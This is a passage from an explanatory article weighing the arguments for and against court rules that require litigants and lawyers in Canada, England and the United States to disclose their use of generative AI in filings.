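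Canadian judges also find the filings of people without lawyers cleaner, but longer and more work to verify, according to Mach (2026) in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*. Requiring people to declare AI use would not make filings shorter. Sir Colin Birss, who led the Civil Justice Council's work on AI, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges who are struggling with claims from people without lawyers, as Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*.

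### Arguments for and against disclosure

#### Checking and scrutiny

Crampton argues mainly that a declaration warns the other side. Lawyers tend to assume that a case cited by a colleague exists and supports the point, and they may read more carefully if they know AI was involved. Diner expected opposing counsel to do most of the checking.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman objected as soon as the notice appeared. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, he sees no cogent reason for a declaration where a person has properly verified the content. But the reader cannot tell whether anyone has verified it. Unlike a bare declaration of AI use, a certificate of checking addresses this directly.

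Disclosure also works poorly as a warning when few people comply. If 300 of 1,000 filings contain generated text and only three disclose it, a lawyer who relies on declarations will examine those three closely and trust the other 297 that contain it. The rule would then make readers less careful with the filings that most need checking.

#### Honest users

Disclosing AI use invites extra scrutiny that a party can usually avoid by staying silent. The Federal Court tried to remove this disadvantage by promising that judges would not draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone. That promise cannot bind the opposing party, and the rule is meant to make that party examine the filing more closely.

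Supporters of disclosure can argue that close scrutiny does not harm an accurate filing, and this is largely true of citations. An honest party may still spend time and money answering insinuations about how it wrote the document. Heavier penalties for failing to disclose AI use would help only if courts could detect undisclosed use, and AI-text detectors are not reliable enough for that. Requiring a certificate from everyone avoids the stigma because it does not single out AI users.

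#### People without lawyers

The English guidance for judges recognises that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have. A rule that deters them from using one could leave them without any advice. The Civil Justice Council made no recommendation on whether these litigants should declare their use of AI. It noted that a declaration would alert the court to possible errors, but that litigants might ignore the requirement. It has since called for urgent work on guidance.

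The Tenth Circuit's rule is harder for people without lawyers to follow than Canada's. Anyone can state that a chatbot produced paragraphs 12–19, but certifying that a court decision supports a legal argument is much more difficult for someone who has never read a decision. Such a person may sign in good faith and still be wrong, so the 14 days that the bankruptcy panel allows for corrections would suit these cases better than an immediate penalty.

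Exempting people who represent themselves would leave out many of those most likely to trust a chatbot. A rule only for them would also be unfair, which the Federal Court gave as a reason for covering lawyers too. Opponents and judges also have interests at stake. Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

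#### Lawyers' work product

American law protects much of a lawyer's preparatory work, such as notes on strategy, from disclosure to the other side. Judge Arteaga's requirement to explain how a party used the tool comes closest to requiring disclosure of this material. A lawyer answering truthfully might have to say that they asked a model to find weaknesses in the client's defence and then rewrote the argument around them.

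In most cases a general description, such as "first draft of the legal argument", should be enough. The Canadian declaration reveals even less, because it only has to list paragraph numbers. The objection is therefore strong against demands for prompts but weak against disclosure itself. Much the same is true of the objection based on lawyer-client confidentiality in Russia.

The Civil Justice Council worried instead that naming the tool might lead readers to think responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software.

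#### AI in ordinary software

The most lasting objection is that judges will soon learn very little from disclosure. The Civil Justice Council expects it to become hard to tell when and how lawyers used AI, as the technology is built into legal software. It also fears that declarations would prompt further questions and delay cases. Garfield Law, a regulated English firm, already uses an AI platform to produce simple claims, so it could accurately make the same declaration on every one, and judges would learn almost nothing from it.

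A threshold like Canada's co-author test delays the problem by excluding minor uses, but if nearly every lawyer lets a model write the first draft, nearly every filing will meet it. Narrower declarations, such as one that a witness chose their own words, should stay useful longer, because that will still matter when every word processor contains a language model. Even here the boundary is uncertain. English lawyers already worry that routine preparation and research could count as "influencing" a statement, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.

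The difficulty of defining AI has also helped stall work on federal rules in the United States, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.
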